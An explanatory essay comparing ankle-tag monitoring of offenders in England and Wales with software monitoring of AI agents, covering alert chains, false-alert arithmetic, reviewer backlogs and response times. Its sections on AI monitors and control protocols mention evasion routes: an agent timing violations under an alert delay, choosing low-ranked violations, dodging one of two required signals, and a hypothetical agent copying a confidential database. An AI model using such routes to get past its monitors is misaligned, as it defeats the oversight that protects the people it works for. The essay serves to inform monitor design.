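# What Electronic Monitoring of Offenders Suggests for Monitoring AI Agents

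## How offender tagging works and how it resembles AI monitoring

Electronic monitoring, or tagging, means checking remotely, usually with an ankle tag, that a person keeps to conditions such as a curfew or an exclusion zone. Courts and prisons have used it since the 1980s. The wearer may be a convicted offender, a defendant on bail awaiting trial, or a prisoner released before the end of their sentence.

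AI developers now have a similar problem. They let AI systems work for hours with access to real computers, and they use other software to watch for misconduct and call a human when something looks wrong. This practice is only a few years old, while tagging has about four decades of records, some of them embarrassing. Those records may offer lessons for monitoring AI, depending on how closely the two systems match.

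### One alert, from ankle to courtroom

England and Wales are a good example because they are among the heaviest users of tagging relative to population, at least among the few countries sampled in *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. Two private companies run the service under contract to the Ministry of Justice. Allied Universal Electronic Monitoring supplies the tags and the monitoring system, while Serco fits the tags and monitors the data.

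Suppose a court grants a man bail on condition that he stays at his mother's flat from 7pm to 7am. The court sends an order to Serco, whose field staff visit the flat, fix a tag to his ankle and install a home unit. A few weeks later, on a Monday, he goes out at 9pm.

The tag works by radio. The government's *Electronic monitoring court bail protocol* describes how the equipment checks how near the wearer is to the home unit and how the monitoring centre receives an alert if he is missing during curfew hours. An alert is an automatic message that a device has registered a possible violation. The wearer may have gone out, the tag may have lost its signal, or the software may have made an error. An alert without a violation is a false alert.

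Staff at Serco's monitoring centre, which is open around the clock, check the record to judge whether the man kept to his curfew. They cannot arrest him, but they can escalate, which means passing the alert to someone with the authority to act on it. For a man on court bail, that is the police. Serco first sends them a short notification and then a "breach pack", a set of documents and evidence that an officer can use to decide what to do. For an absence on Monday night, the contract gives Serco until noon on Wednesday to send the pack.

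Police forces follow a process known as "receive, assess, decide, update". Officers assess the information they receive, decide whether it warrants investigation or action, and tell Serco what they decided. If they arrest the man, he goes back before a court, which can bail him again on the same or different conditions or hold him in custody until trial.

An alert becomes a breach only somewhere along this path, once it has been reviewed and judged to show a failure to keep to the monitoring conditions. Officials use "breach" more loosely, and a "breach pack" can go out before anyone with authority has decided that a breach took place. The distinction matters when reading the statistics, because there can be many times more alerts than breaches.

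On Monday night, the tag only sent a message. The door was never locked, and the man could go wherever he liked from nine o'clock until an officer found him. A tag works only through how people respond to its message, or how the wearer expects them to respond.

### Types of tag, and who answers for whom

The man in the example has a curfew tag, also known as a radio-frequency tag, which shows only whether the wearer is at the right address at the right time. The other two main types collect different information.

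A location tag uses satellite positioning (GPS) and can record the wearer's movements 24 hours a day. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Electronic Monitoring Statistics Publication, England and Wales* (2026), officials use it to check that someone stays out of an exclusion zone or attends an appointment, or to keep a trail of where they have been. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Electronic monitoring* explains that police can consult this trail to confirm where a wearer was at the time of an offence. A location tag can therefore be useful even when nobody is watching it live, which is less true of a curfew tag.

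An alcohol tag detects alcohol in the wearer's sweat. A court can ban someone from drinking for up to 120 days after an alcohol-related crime, and a prison leaver can have a similar or looser condition. Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* (2026) reports the ministry's figure that, in June 2026, alcohol tags registered neither drinking nor tampering on 98.3% of the days that people wore them. About 5,100 people had an alcohol tag at the time. If all of them wore it every day, the remaining 1.7% would mean alerts for nearly 90 people on an average day.

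Location tags are the most common type. At the end of March 2026, 16,264 people had one, compared with 8,781 with curfew tags and 5,080 with alcohol tags. Some people wear two. The location figure includes people on immigration bail who carry a device instead of wearing one and periodically confirm their identity on it with a biometric check.

On 31 March 2026, 28,687 people had monitoring equipment. The same alert can go to different people depending on why the wearer has a tag. The table combines the ministry's counts with the National Audit Office's account of who does what. "Probation" is the service that supervises offenders outside prison.

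| Reason for the tag | People, March 2026 | Who requests it | Who responds to a breach | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release from prison | 10,601 (37%) | Prison or Parole Board | Probation | Work with the wearer on compliance, new conditions, formal warning, recall to prison |
| Court bail | 9,674 (34%) | Court | Police | Bail on the same or new conditions, custody |
| Immigration bail | 4,392 (15%) | Home Office | Home Office | New conditions, priority for the case, detention for removal, arrest, prosecution |
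| Community or suspended sentence | 3,922 (14%) | Court | Probation | Work with the wearer on compliance, new conditions, formal warning, return to court |
| "Specials" (high or very high risk of serious harm) | 98 (under 0.5%) | Prison and Home Office | Probation, police and Home Office | As for prison leavers, or as for immigration cases |

Two people who wear the same tag and break the same curfew can face different responses. If one is on bail, the breach goes to the police, who also have burglaries and assaults to deal with. If the other is on home detention curfew, which lets some prisoners out early if they stay at an approved address for set hours, the breach goes to a probation officer, who may know the wearer well and can respond with anything from a conversation to a recall to prison. The system also sorts people by risk. Serco's contract requires a faster reaction for the "specials",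 a group of about a hundred people that includes terrorism and serious organised crime cases.

People can stay in the official caseload for some time during lost contact, a period in which the monitor receives no usable data about the person it should be watching. Under the definition in the Ministry of Justice's *Technical note* (2026), a person counts as tagged once staff have assigned equipment on a successful visit, entered the details that monitoring requires and confirmed at least one working installation. The device doesn't have to be sending data today. In June 2026 officials closed expired orders that were still open on Serco's database, including some where the equipment had sent no data for more than 14 days, and the total fell. The Ministry's *Electronic monitoring caseload* puts it at 27,496 on 30 September.

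### What a tag can and cannot prevent

Engineers call a device tamper-resistant if it is hard to interfere with, like a safe, and tamper-evident if it detects and reports interference but does not prevent it, like a shop's glass display case with an alarm. A tag can have some of both qualities, but the legal rules rely heavily on tamper evidence. *Electronic tags*, the government's public guide, says that damaging or tampering with the tag or the home unit is itself a breach, and that the wearer could go back to court or to prison for it. That rule only works if the tampering is detected and somebody acts on it.

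A similar distinction, between incapacitation and deterrence, applies to the wearer's conduct. Incapacitation removes a person's ability to commit an act, whatever they want, as a locked cell does for burglary. Deterrence leads a person to refrain from an act because they expect a penalty. A tag works mostly by deterrence, which, unlike incapacitation, requires the wearer to expect a penalty and care about it.

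*Electronic monitoring in practice*, published by the Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates in October 2026, lists public protection, victim safety, rehabilitation and compliance among the expected purposes of tagging, and describes a growing reliance on it as an alternative to custody. That reliance gives the difference between deterrence and incapacitation practical importance. A cell physically restrains an offender but a tag only reports on them, so when a tag replaces a cell, the people who respond to its reports have to make up for the lost restraint.

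### AI agents and the software that watches them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. For example, someone might ask it to find and fix a bug in a company's payment software. The model writes a command, another program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before a person looks at the work. The agent may be able to read private files, change code or send messages, because the job requires it.

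An AI monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions and raises alerts or blocks steps. The monitor commonly scores each action by how suspicious it looks, and a person gets an alert when the score is above a threshold the company chooses. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also produces more false alerts.

A monitor that reads a log after an AI agent has acted works like a tag, since it can report what happened but someone else must respond. If the agent has to wait for the monitor to approve every command, the monitor can incapacitate it by blocking any step it recognises as harmful. Waiting for approval also slows the agent down, so companies have a reason to prefer checking the log afterwards.

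An AI control protocol is a set of monitors, limits and human checks meant to keep an agent's work safe even if the agent has harmful aims. For the payment software, a protocol might deny the agent access to customer records, have a monitor score every command, and send the highest-scoring ones to an engineer. The people who write a protocol plan for harmful aims because they cannot rule them out, whether or not they believe this particular agent has them. The reasoning behind bail is somewhat similar, since the man in his mother's flat has not been to trial. In tagging, the counterpart to the protocol is the whole arrangement of order, tag, monitoring centre and police.

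### The two chains side by side

| Stage | Tagging in England and Wales | Monitoring an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting conditions | A court, prison, parole board or the Home Office orders a tag and sets a curfew, zone or drinking ban | A company decides which tools and data the agent may use, and for what |
| Collecting data | The tag records presence, location or alcohol | Software logs the agent's commands and their results |
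| Raising an alert | The equipment registers a possible violation | The monitor's score passes a threshold |
| First review | Serco's staff check the record | A second model or a human reviewer reads the flagged actions |
| Escalation | Serco sends a notification and a breach pack to police, probation or the Home Office | The reviewer passes the case to someone who can stop the agent |
| Action | Officials warn, arrest, change conditions or recall to prison | Staff block a step, withdraw access or shut the agent down |
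| Final decision | A court decides on custody or new conditions in bail cases | The company decides whether to restrict, retrain or withdraw the model |

The two systems are most alike in the middle rows of the table. In both, a machine produces a signal, someone with little power decides whether it means anything, and someone with more power hears about it later. Each handover takes time and loses information.

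The resemblance is weaker in what is measured and in who judges the result. A tag measures one or two simple facts, such as whether the wearer is at home, while an AI monitor may have access to nearly everything the agent does and has to interpret it. A tag can raise a false alert because its signal dropped, but a monitor can raise one because a legitimate command looked like a deceptive one, which is harder for a reviewer to settle. AI monitoring usually has no equivalent of the court, so the company that runs the agent and profits from its work also judges its conduct.

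Unlike an AI agent, a wearer also has legal rights that limit what the authorities may do. An agent can take more steps in a minute than a person takes in an hour, and a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. An agent may also begin each task with no record of the one before, so it may not remember an earlier warning as a wearer would.

Evidence from tagging can help answer three questions. The first is how quickly someone must respond to a violation. The response delay is the time from a violation to an action that stops it or limits its harm, so an immediate alert is of little use if nobody acts on it for days. The second is whether knowing that someone is watching changes conduct. If it does, monitoring can prevent some harm without having to detect it. Otherwise, monitoring can reduce harm only through detection and response. The third is how false alerts affect the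 people who review them. Reviewers who receive many false alerts may develop alert fatigue, which means they pay less attention to later alerts, including real ones.

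## Why rare violations produce mostly false alerts

If violations are rare enough, a monitor that classifies 99% of cases correctly can still send its reviewers almost nothing but false alerts.

### One day's alerts

Precision, the share of alerts that are raised by real violations, depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of monitored people, periods or actions that involve a violation. The detection rate is the share of violations that set off an alert, and the false-alert rate is the share of harmless cases that set one off.

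A hypothetical company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, 10 of them harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of the harmful sessions and flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, the 10 harmful sessions produce 9.5 alerts and the 99,990 harmless ones produce about 1,000. Reviewers therefore get about 1,009 alerts, under 1% of them true. At five minutes each, checking one day's alerts takes about 84 hours.

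Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer for any set of numbers. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alert rate:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b × d is the share of all sessions that produce a true alert, and (1 − b) × f is the share that produce a false one.

Before any alert, the odds that a session is harmful are about 1 to 10,000. An alert multiplies those odds by d ÷ f, which is 95, raising them to about 1 to 105. The alert is strong evidence, but the odds started so low that the session is still very probably harmless.

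If engineers cut the false-alert rate to 0.1% without missing any more violations, reviewers would get about 109 alerts a day, just under 9% of them true, and could check them in about nine hours. Raising detection from 95% to 100% instead would add one true alert every two days on average and still leave fewer than 1% of alerts true.

### Axelsson's argument and what followed

Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He argued that false alerts limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

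In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes a million log entries a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each touching about ten entries. Counting every ten entries as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alert rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. At 1 in 1,000, the network's one security officer gets about 100 false alerts a day and two true ones. Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring about the alarm, even with enough time to check every alert.

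Several detectors with published results had false-alert rates ten to a thousand times higher than the scenario allowed, though the best came close to the limit. The argument's weak point is its inputs, starting with Axelsson's base rate, which was an educated guess. Nobody had tested how many false alerts a security officer would tolerate, so Axelsson relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships.

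Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, turned the argument into a staffing estimate. A large network that received 2.5 terabytes a day would take in about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.37% of them, and an analyst could clear 12 alerts an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. No one would hire that many, and Erbacher grants that checking whole sessions is less of a problem than checking packets. But the estimate shows that a false-alert rate has to be judged together with the volume of traffic it applies to.

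Erbacher also found that researchers use the same terms for different quantities. Some define the "false alarm rate" as the share of harmless events that raise an alert, and others as the share of alerts that are false. The invented company's monitor has a rate of 1% by the first definition and 99% by the second. Accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, is an even worse measure, because the company's monitor scores about 99% while one that never raised an alert would score 99.99%.

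Tests of AI monitors can lead to the same mistake, because researchers fill them with misconduct to have something to detect. If half the sessions in a test were harmful, the company's monitor would have a precision of 99%, compared with under 1% in daily use. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), one such test, avoids this by reporting the share of misbehaviour missed and the share of harmless behaviour flagged, neither of which depends on the base rate.

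Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, likewise reject scores that shift with the share of harmful cases. They report how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging less than 10% of harmless conversations. That is a sensible way to compare monitors, but a company with 100,000 sessions a day would get about 10,000 false alerts daily if its monitor flagged 10% of harmless sessions.

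### Where to set the threshold

The company cut its false alert rate from 1% to 0.1% without missing more violations, which requires a better monitor. With its existing monitor, the company can only move the alert threshold, and raising it reduces false alerts but misses more violations. The last row of this table shows a plausible result of raising the threshold, again with invented numbers.

| Monitor | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Review time | Harmful sessions missed |
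|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours | 0.5 |
| Better monitor | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% | 9 hours | 0.5 |
| Original, higher threshold | 6 | 100 | 5.7% | 9 hours | 4 |

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes the same choice for lie-detector tests of US government staff. Suppose 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators. A "suspicious" threshold that catches 16 of them would also implicate about 1,600 innocent people, even if the test were more accurate than the Council thought realistic. A "friendly" threshold implicates far fewer innocent people but lets most violators pass. The Council inferred that several agencies had chosen friendly thresholds, and worried that officials then treated a pass as clearance, even though a pass is weak evidence of innocence when hardly anyone fails.

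*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) argues against raising a threshold like the company's. Its detector for malicious commands produced far more false alerts than expected, but the paper still prefers having analysts sift through them to risking missed attacks.

The invented figures give some support to this view. At the original threshold, reviewers spend about nine hours for each harmful session they find. That time is well spent if the session would have leaked a customer database, but not if it would only have produced a rude email. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) covers measures that account for this in a single score by including the base rate or the seriousness of each kind of error. Low precision alone doesn't show that a threshold is wrong, but more alerts are preferable only if the company has enough reviewers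 to check them.

### When alerts outrun reviewers

Suppose the company employs ten reviewers who each check alerts for seven hours a day. They can clear 840 alerts a day, but 1,009 arrive, so the backlog grows by about 169 a day. The monitor still detects 95% of harmful sessions, but after a month a new alert waits about six days for review if the reviewers take alerts in order.

The company could discard 17% of alerts at random, which would lose 1.6 true ones a day. It could have reviewers take the newest alerts first, but then they would check some promptly and never reach others. It could also ask them to spend four minutes on each alert instead of five, though they might notice less.

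Hiring two more reviewers would bring capacity to exactly 84 hours, which is still too little because alerts arrive unevenly and reviewers cannot save an idle hour in the morning for a busy afternoon. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, alerts arrive at random and one reviewer clears an average of 12 an hour. The average wait before review starts is 5 minutes if 6 alerts arrive each hour, 15 minutes if 9 arrive, and 55 minutes if 11 arrive. Reviewers who must respond quickly therefore need a lot of spare time, which managers may mistake for idleness.

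Some real alert queues are far beyond this point. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a hospital in Tennessee where staff opened patient records about 1.8 million times each workday and set off more than 30,000 privacy alerts. At five minutes each, one day's alerts would take more than 2,500 hours to check.

All these calculations also assume that reviewers recognise the true alerts they see. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on AI agents, varied the assumed success rate of human review. When that rate fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that had to go to a human rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. If overload makes reviewers less reliable, it may also increase their workload.

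### Three ways to cut the volume

The easiest filter is to ignore brief alerts. In a formal version from *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), software raises an alert only if the estimated risk stays above the threshold for a set number of consecutive events. Massachusetts similarly allows one type of GPS tag a default grace period of 90 minutes when it misses its hourly call to the monitoring system, according to the state's *Appendix A Global Positioning System Monitoring Alerts*.

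Briefly delaying hospital alarms can reduce the number of false ones. In one study covered by *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a 14-second delay removed half of the false alarms in an intensive care unit, and a 19-second delay removed two-thirds. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that a 10-second delay could cut alarms by 11% to 55%, depending on the vital sign, but warns that its data cannot show which of the brief alarms would have become serious.

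The delay also postpones the alert for every real emergency. A patient's oxygen level does not change in response to the hospital's alarm settings, but a person or an AI agent that learns the length of the delay may be able to keep a violation shorter than that. The number of alerts would then fall because some violations no longer triggered them, which would look like success to reviewers.

Ranking alerts by risk keeps all of them but puts the worrying ones first. The Orange County Probation Department's *Continuous Electronic Monitoring with GPS* (2025) tells technicians in California to handle critical alerts in order of priority and within 24 hours. Without a deadline, reviewers may never reach the alerts at the bottom of an overloaded queue.

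Ranking people by risk can waste effort even when nobody tries to exploit the ranking. *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (Schneier, 2010) quotes an analysis which found that screening people in proportion to their estimated risk is no more efficient than picking them at random, because officers keep rechecking the same innocent people. Alerts may also come mostly from a few subjects. In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, 10% of patients caused more than half of all alarms.

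A violator who knows how alerts are ranked can choose the violations that rank lowest. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) make this objection to any fixed ranking in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, and train software to choose partly at random which alerts to investigate. In their tests on fraud and network intrusion, this did better than the usual rankings in nearly all cases, against an attacker who knew the policy but not the next random choice. Yan and colleagues randomise the order in which auditors take up each category of alert, and limit the time spent on each so that no category takes it all.

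Violators can also be deterred by knowing their own rank. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, imagine an attacker with a 60% chance of being ranked high-risk. Basic screening stops 20% of attacks and the thorough search for high-risk passengers stops 85%, so an attacker who doesn't know their rank succeeds 41% of the time. If the attacker instead learns their rank first, and gives up when the chance of success is below 25%, those ranked high-risk don't attack and the overall chance of a successful attack falls to 32%. This drop depends entirely on the attacker being willing to give up. More generally, Martonosi and Barnett find that improving basic screening for everyone may reduce attacks more than improving the ranking, because it also catches attackers wrongly ranked low-risk.

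Requiring a second independent signal improves precision the most. Suppose the company adds another monitor that detects 80% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and sends reviewers only the sessions that both monitors flag. On its own, the new monitor would produce 5,000 false alerts a day. Together, the two produce about 58 alerts a day, 13% of them true, and reviewers need less than five hours to check them. The company also misses about two more harmful sessions a day than it would with the original monitor alone.

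In an even more successful case from the hospital-alarm review, software that checked heart-rate alarms against the patient's blood pressure suppressed 90.3% of false alarms for a racing heart but only 0.54% of true ones.

The gain from a second monitor depends on its errors being independent of the first one's. Two AI monitors that read the same log may both flag the same legitimate command as an attack. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alerts, about 500 would remain and precision would be 1.5%. The same goes for human reviewers. The National Research Council points out that examiners who see a colleague's verdict before giving their own will agree more often and will probably be less accurate.

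If the monitored party learns that an alert needs both signals, it only has to avoid one, presumably the easier one. The company could also check a random 5% of the alerts that its filter removes, which in this example would add about 48 alerts and four hours of work a day. These checks would find a missed harmful session only about once every ten days, but they would show whether the filter was starting to fail, and nobody could predict which alerts would be checked.

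### The time budget

Even a true alert can arrive too late. A response prevents harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

The time an alert waits in the queue is part of the response time. Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to copy a confidential database to an outside server. The monitor raises an alert after one minute, a reviewer takes five minutes to judge it, and an engineer takes two to cut off access. These steps take eight minutes, which is fast enough to stop the copying. The 15-minute wait from the queue with 9 alerts an hour raises the total to 23 minutes, by which time the agent has copied the whole database.

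Each filter uses some of this time budget. A delay postpones detection, a low-ranked alert waits longer for review, and a second signal may take time to appear. With the Massachusetts grace period, a tag that lost contact just after its hourly call could go unreported for two and a half hours. In England, the breach pack about the man who left his mother's flat on Monday night could take 39 hours to reach the police. That may be soon enough to deal with a pattern of late nights, but it is too late to prevent an assault on Monday evening.

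Monitors of AI agents can have much less time to raise an alert. Pramod and colleagues measure this time as a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In their test, the median window was 10 messages when the harm came from the user and 2 when it came from hostile text from a tool. An alert after the window is too late, since nobody can take back stolen data. Monitors that were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones often failed to flag user-led harm within the window.

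No human can review an alert in the time an agent takes to send two messages. The company could have software pause the session at once and let a person decide afterwards, but then every false alert would interrupt someone's work. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many such interruptions are tolerable when a monitor can stop a robot arm and make it start again. In one of their main tests, 66 of 481 attempts failed, a far higher base rate than the company's. Yet even an ideal detector, which spotted every failure immediately, could stop only 2.0% to 3.3% of the successful attempts before the unnecessary restarts took more time than the detector saved.

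The acceptable false-alert rate falls as failures become rarer and rises as a failure becomes more harmful relative to an interruption. The invented company's original monitor would pause about 105 harmless sessions for every harmful one. Automatic pausing would be worthwhile only if preventing one harmful session did more good than 105 interruptions did harm.

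## Equipment tests and records of how wearers drop out of monitoring

The calculations about false alerts assumed that the monitor receives data, but sometimes a tag sends none. The wearer may have run away, but he may also have forgotten to charge the battery or be visiting a friend in a basement flat, and in each case staff at the monitoring centre see the same gap. How well they can tell these cases apart depends partly on the equipment.

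### What a tag must detect

In 2016 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, published a standard for location tags, the *Criminal Justice Offender Tracking System Standard*. The Institute's article *The Role of Equipment Performance Standards in Correctional Settings* (2017) traces the standard to 2006, when a group of corrections officers noted that the field had no agreed requirements for tags and no way to identify the models that met them.

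The standard sets minimum requirements for several kinds of event. The times below are for "active" tags, which report in close to real time.

| Event | What the tag must do |
|---|---|
| Someone cuts the strap | Register it within 5 seconds and report it within 3 minutes |
| The wearer breaks a zone rule | Alert the agency within 4 minutes |
| The battery runs low | Warn the wearer first, or at the same time as the agency, before the battery is empty |
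| The tag cannot find its location | Detect this and alert the agency |
| The tag cannot communicate for an hour | Detect this and alert the agency |

"Passive" tags store their data and upload it later, typically once a day. The agency must get an alert within 15 minutes of the upload, but it may still learn of a zone violation the day after it happened.

The tag must also place the wearer within 10 metres of the true position 90% of the time in the open, and within 30 metres in a building similar to a house. A tag that records one position a minute produces 1,440 a day, so 144 of them could be off by more than the permitted distance and the tag would still meet the requirement. If the wearer lives next to an exclusion zone, some of those errors could look like violations.

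To test a tag model, a laboratory mounts a sample on a plastic pipe at about ankle height. Depending on the test, the tag may also need a charged battery, a good mobile connection, little cloud and a clear view of the sky. For some tests, a machine keeps the tag moving so that it does not switch to a resting mode. If one sample fails, the model normally fails.

Three further, optional tests check whether a tag can recognise different kinds of deliberate interference with its signals without raising false alerts when the signal has simply dropped. The National Institute of Justice made these features optional because many suppliers did not offer them, and it wanted enough competition to keep prices down. A tag can therefore meet the standard without being able to tell deliberate interference from poor reception.

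### A strap that must come off within a minute

In one of the standard's safety tests, a tester cuts the strap with disposable medical scissors. The model fails if this takes more than a minute, a requirement that seems to defeat the purpose of a tag.

CJTEC's *Location Tracking Systems for Community Supervision*, a guide from a technology programme linked to the Institute, explains that the rule protects the wearer's health and safety and limits the agency's liability. An ambulance crew may need to remove the tag quickly if, for instance, the wearer has broken an ankle.

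A strap that a paramedic can remove will not hold a determined wearer for long. Under the standard, the tag therefore only has to be tamper-evident, meaning that the wearer can remove it but the agency should know within three minutes.

CJTEC reports that some agencies increasingly ask suppliers for hardened straps, which resist tampering. They argue that a tougher strap discourages removal and reduces the number of lost devices. If the tag also raises an alert while the wearer is still struggling with the strap, officers may have time to respond. But a tag with such a strap does not meet the standard, and an agency that uses it takes on the risk that the strap will delay medical treatment. At least one manufacturer ships its hardened straps separately and makes the agency acknowledge that using them breaks the safety requirement.

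The benefit of a hardened strap depends on how quickly someone can respond. An extra 15 minutes before it breaks could matter a great deal if a patrol car is 10 minutes away and the officers treat the alert as urgent. It would matter very little for the man on bail at his mother's flat, whose breach pack could take 39 hours to reach the police. An agency that responds slowly would be accepting a medical risk for a delay it cannot use.

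A company that runs an AI agent has an easier choice. It can make the agent's access to files and tools depend on a working monitor, so that the agent cannot act if the log stops. This would interrupt legitimate work whenever the monitor failed, but it would not usually endanger anyone's health.

### How real devices perform

The standard is voluntary, and in early 2017 there was no programme to certify that particular models met it. The National Institute of Justice was looking for organisations to run one. One difficulty was that agencies often receive refurbished tags under their contracts, and these may not perform like the new tags a laboratory tested.

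Without a certificate to rely on, agencies had to write good requirements of their own. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, compared a draft of the standard with the purchasing and policy documents of nine agencies, across ten areas of performance. The draft was at least as strict in 81% of the comparisons and less strict in 6%, with the rest unclear. In 31% of all the comparisons, the agency had no requirement at all. Agencies had therefore often not told suppliers what a good tag should do, though this doesn't prove that their tags were bad.

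When California tested its tags around 2011, batteries ran out early, cases cracked, tamper alerts failed and some locations were wrong by as much as three miles, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2013. Officials decided that the devices, then used across half the state, endangered the public, and replaced them with another company's. The three-mile error was a worst case, so it isn't directly comparable with a requirement to be within 10 metres 90% of the time, but it is large enough to show a man at home when he was in another town, or the reverse.

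A tag that passes every test will still meet worse conditions on an ankle than on a pipe under a clear sky. CJTEC says false alarms from weak satellite signals are common, especially indoors, underground and among tall buildings. Newer tags can also use mobile masts and Wi-Fi to find their position, which helps in cities. In rural areas with poor mobile coverage, a tag may find its position but be unable to report it.

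The standard requires that a tag store at least ten days of unreported positions and that the agency be able to recover them even after the battery has died. If the wearer later comes back into coverage or hands over the tag, staff can find out where he went.

### Wearers who never get a tag

Some people drop out of monitoring before it begins. In England and Wales, Serco tagged only 45% of adults within the standard two attempts in 2025, according to the National Audit Office. The figure rose to 62% in the first four months of 2026. Serco receives about 220 new orders on an average day, so even at the 2026 rate, roughly 80 people a day would have no tag after two attempts.

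Some people ordered to wear a tag refuse it or are out when the fitter calls. Others go untagged through no fault of their own, for example because the order arrives late or gives the wrong address. The prison and probation service estimates that one order in four contains some kind of error. Court staff told auditors that they often type orders by hand during live hearings. A new ordering system was supposed to fix this, but in May 2026 about 21% of the orders sent through it still had errors.

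Serco's contract requires it, in 95% of adult cases, to make two attempts to fit a tag by midnight on the day after it receives an order. The target counts attempts whether or not a tag is fitted. Serco met it in February 2026, but 38% of the people it visited still had no tag. A manager who looked only at the target would have thought that fitting was going well.

Delays also increase the number of people without a tag at any one time. In October 2024, after Serco had taken over the service and the government had begun releasing prisoners early, 7,000 visits to fit, check or remove tags were more than three days late. Serco cut this backlog to under 400 the following month. The problem was smaller two years later, but EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late* (2026) reports that inspectors judged only 55% of location and curfew tags to have been fitted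 promptly.

### Wearers whose tags go quiet

Wearers have to charge their tags every day. The US standard assumes that a one-piece tag takes about two hours to charge. Most of these tags still plug into the wall while on the wearer's leg, so he has to stay beside a socket. Some suppliers now sell portable chargers that let him move around.

Some newer tags can run for more than 100 hours in good conditions. CJTEC says agencies generally still tell wearers to charge them every day, because a regular habit prevents low-battery alerts, which create a lot of work for officers. The agencies evidently attribute flat batteries largely to irregular charging, but a battery can also fail. The standard requires it to survive 365 charges, which is a year of daily charging, and a refurbished tag may be older than that.

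Few alerts come from wearers removing their devices, though removal gets the most attention. Colorado counted about 89,000 alerts in six months of 2012–13, or around 490 a day. Only about 600, or three a day, were for tampering. Officers would have to pick each tamper alert out from about 150 others, and some would be false, since a damaged strap or a faulty sensor can also set one off.

A wearer can also keep his tag on and charged but ignore his conditions. This is a breach without lost contact, and it is the case tagging handles best, because the monitoring centre at least has a record of what he did.

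It is harder to establish how often such breaches happen. The National Audit Office tried to find out what proportion of wearers in England and Wales break their conditions, but the data were not good enough. The low rate of alerts from alcohol tags is a partial answer, but it excludes days when nobody was wearing the tag, and those days may matter most.

### Counting the unmonitored

In March 2026, about 8,900 people in England and Wales had an active tagging order but no recorded tag, 24% of everyone who was supposed to have a tag. HM Prison and Probation Service, the agency that oversees the tagging contracts, was reviewing these cases because it did not know how many people were actually missing a required tag. Some of the orders had ended, but staff had left them open by mistake.

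The figure of 8,900 also excluded people whose tags had stopped transmitting, because those people were still in the official caseload. The agency has since adopted a wider definition of "unmonitored", which covers people who have never had a tag fitted and people whose device has been disconnected for 14 days or more.

The Ministry of Justice's first count, in July, was approximately 5,450 unmonitored people (Dunton, 2026, *Watchdog sounds alarm on MoJ’s tagging ambitions*). This is lower than the March figure of 8,900 even though the July count used a wider definition, which suggests that at least 3,450 of the March cases were errors or had been resolved by July. The ministry published more on monitoring status later that month. Solicitor News noted that officials were still working on the data and the method.

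The agency considers it tolerable for up to 15% of people with an active order to be unmonitored, but has acknowledged that the true share is probably higher. A rough calculation suggests it is between 16% and 20%, assuming that the other untagged cases really were mistakes. At the end of June, the Ministry of Justice recorded 27,861 people as having equipment. If none of the 5,450 unmonitored people had ever had a tag, they would be additional to that number and make up 16% of the total. If all of them had tags that had stopped transmitting, they would already be included in it and make up 20%.

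The agency cannot reliably say how long these people go unmonitored or whether they reoffend during that time. It reviews serious further offences for links to tagging failures and has not found an increase. That is mildly reassuring, but the evidence is weak because the agency did not have an accurate list of who was unmonitored. Its records also cannot show how much tagging would have reduced crime among these people.

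A company could easily repeat with software the earlier mistake of counting quiet tags as tagged people. If it counts every AI agent with an assigned monitor as monitored, it will include an agent whose log stopped two weeks ago. If it counts only the agents that send logs, it will miss any agent that never had a monitor. The company needs to compare an independent list of all running agents with the logs that have arrived recently.

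### Evasion, neglect or fault

None of these totals shows how many people were trying to escape monitoring, because each type of gap or alert can also have an innocent cause.

| What staff see | Neglect or fault | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|
| No tag on record | Wrong address, late order, order left open by mistake | The person refuses the tag or avoids the visit |
| Empty battery | The wearer forgot, or the battery is worn out | The wearer chose not to charge it |
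| No signal | Poor coverage, thick walls, equipment failure | Interference with the tag |
| Tamper alert | Damaged strap, faulty sensor, medical emergency | The wearer removed the tag |
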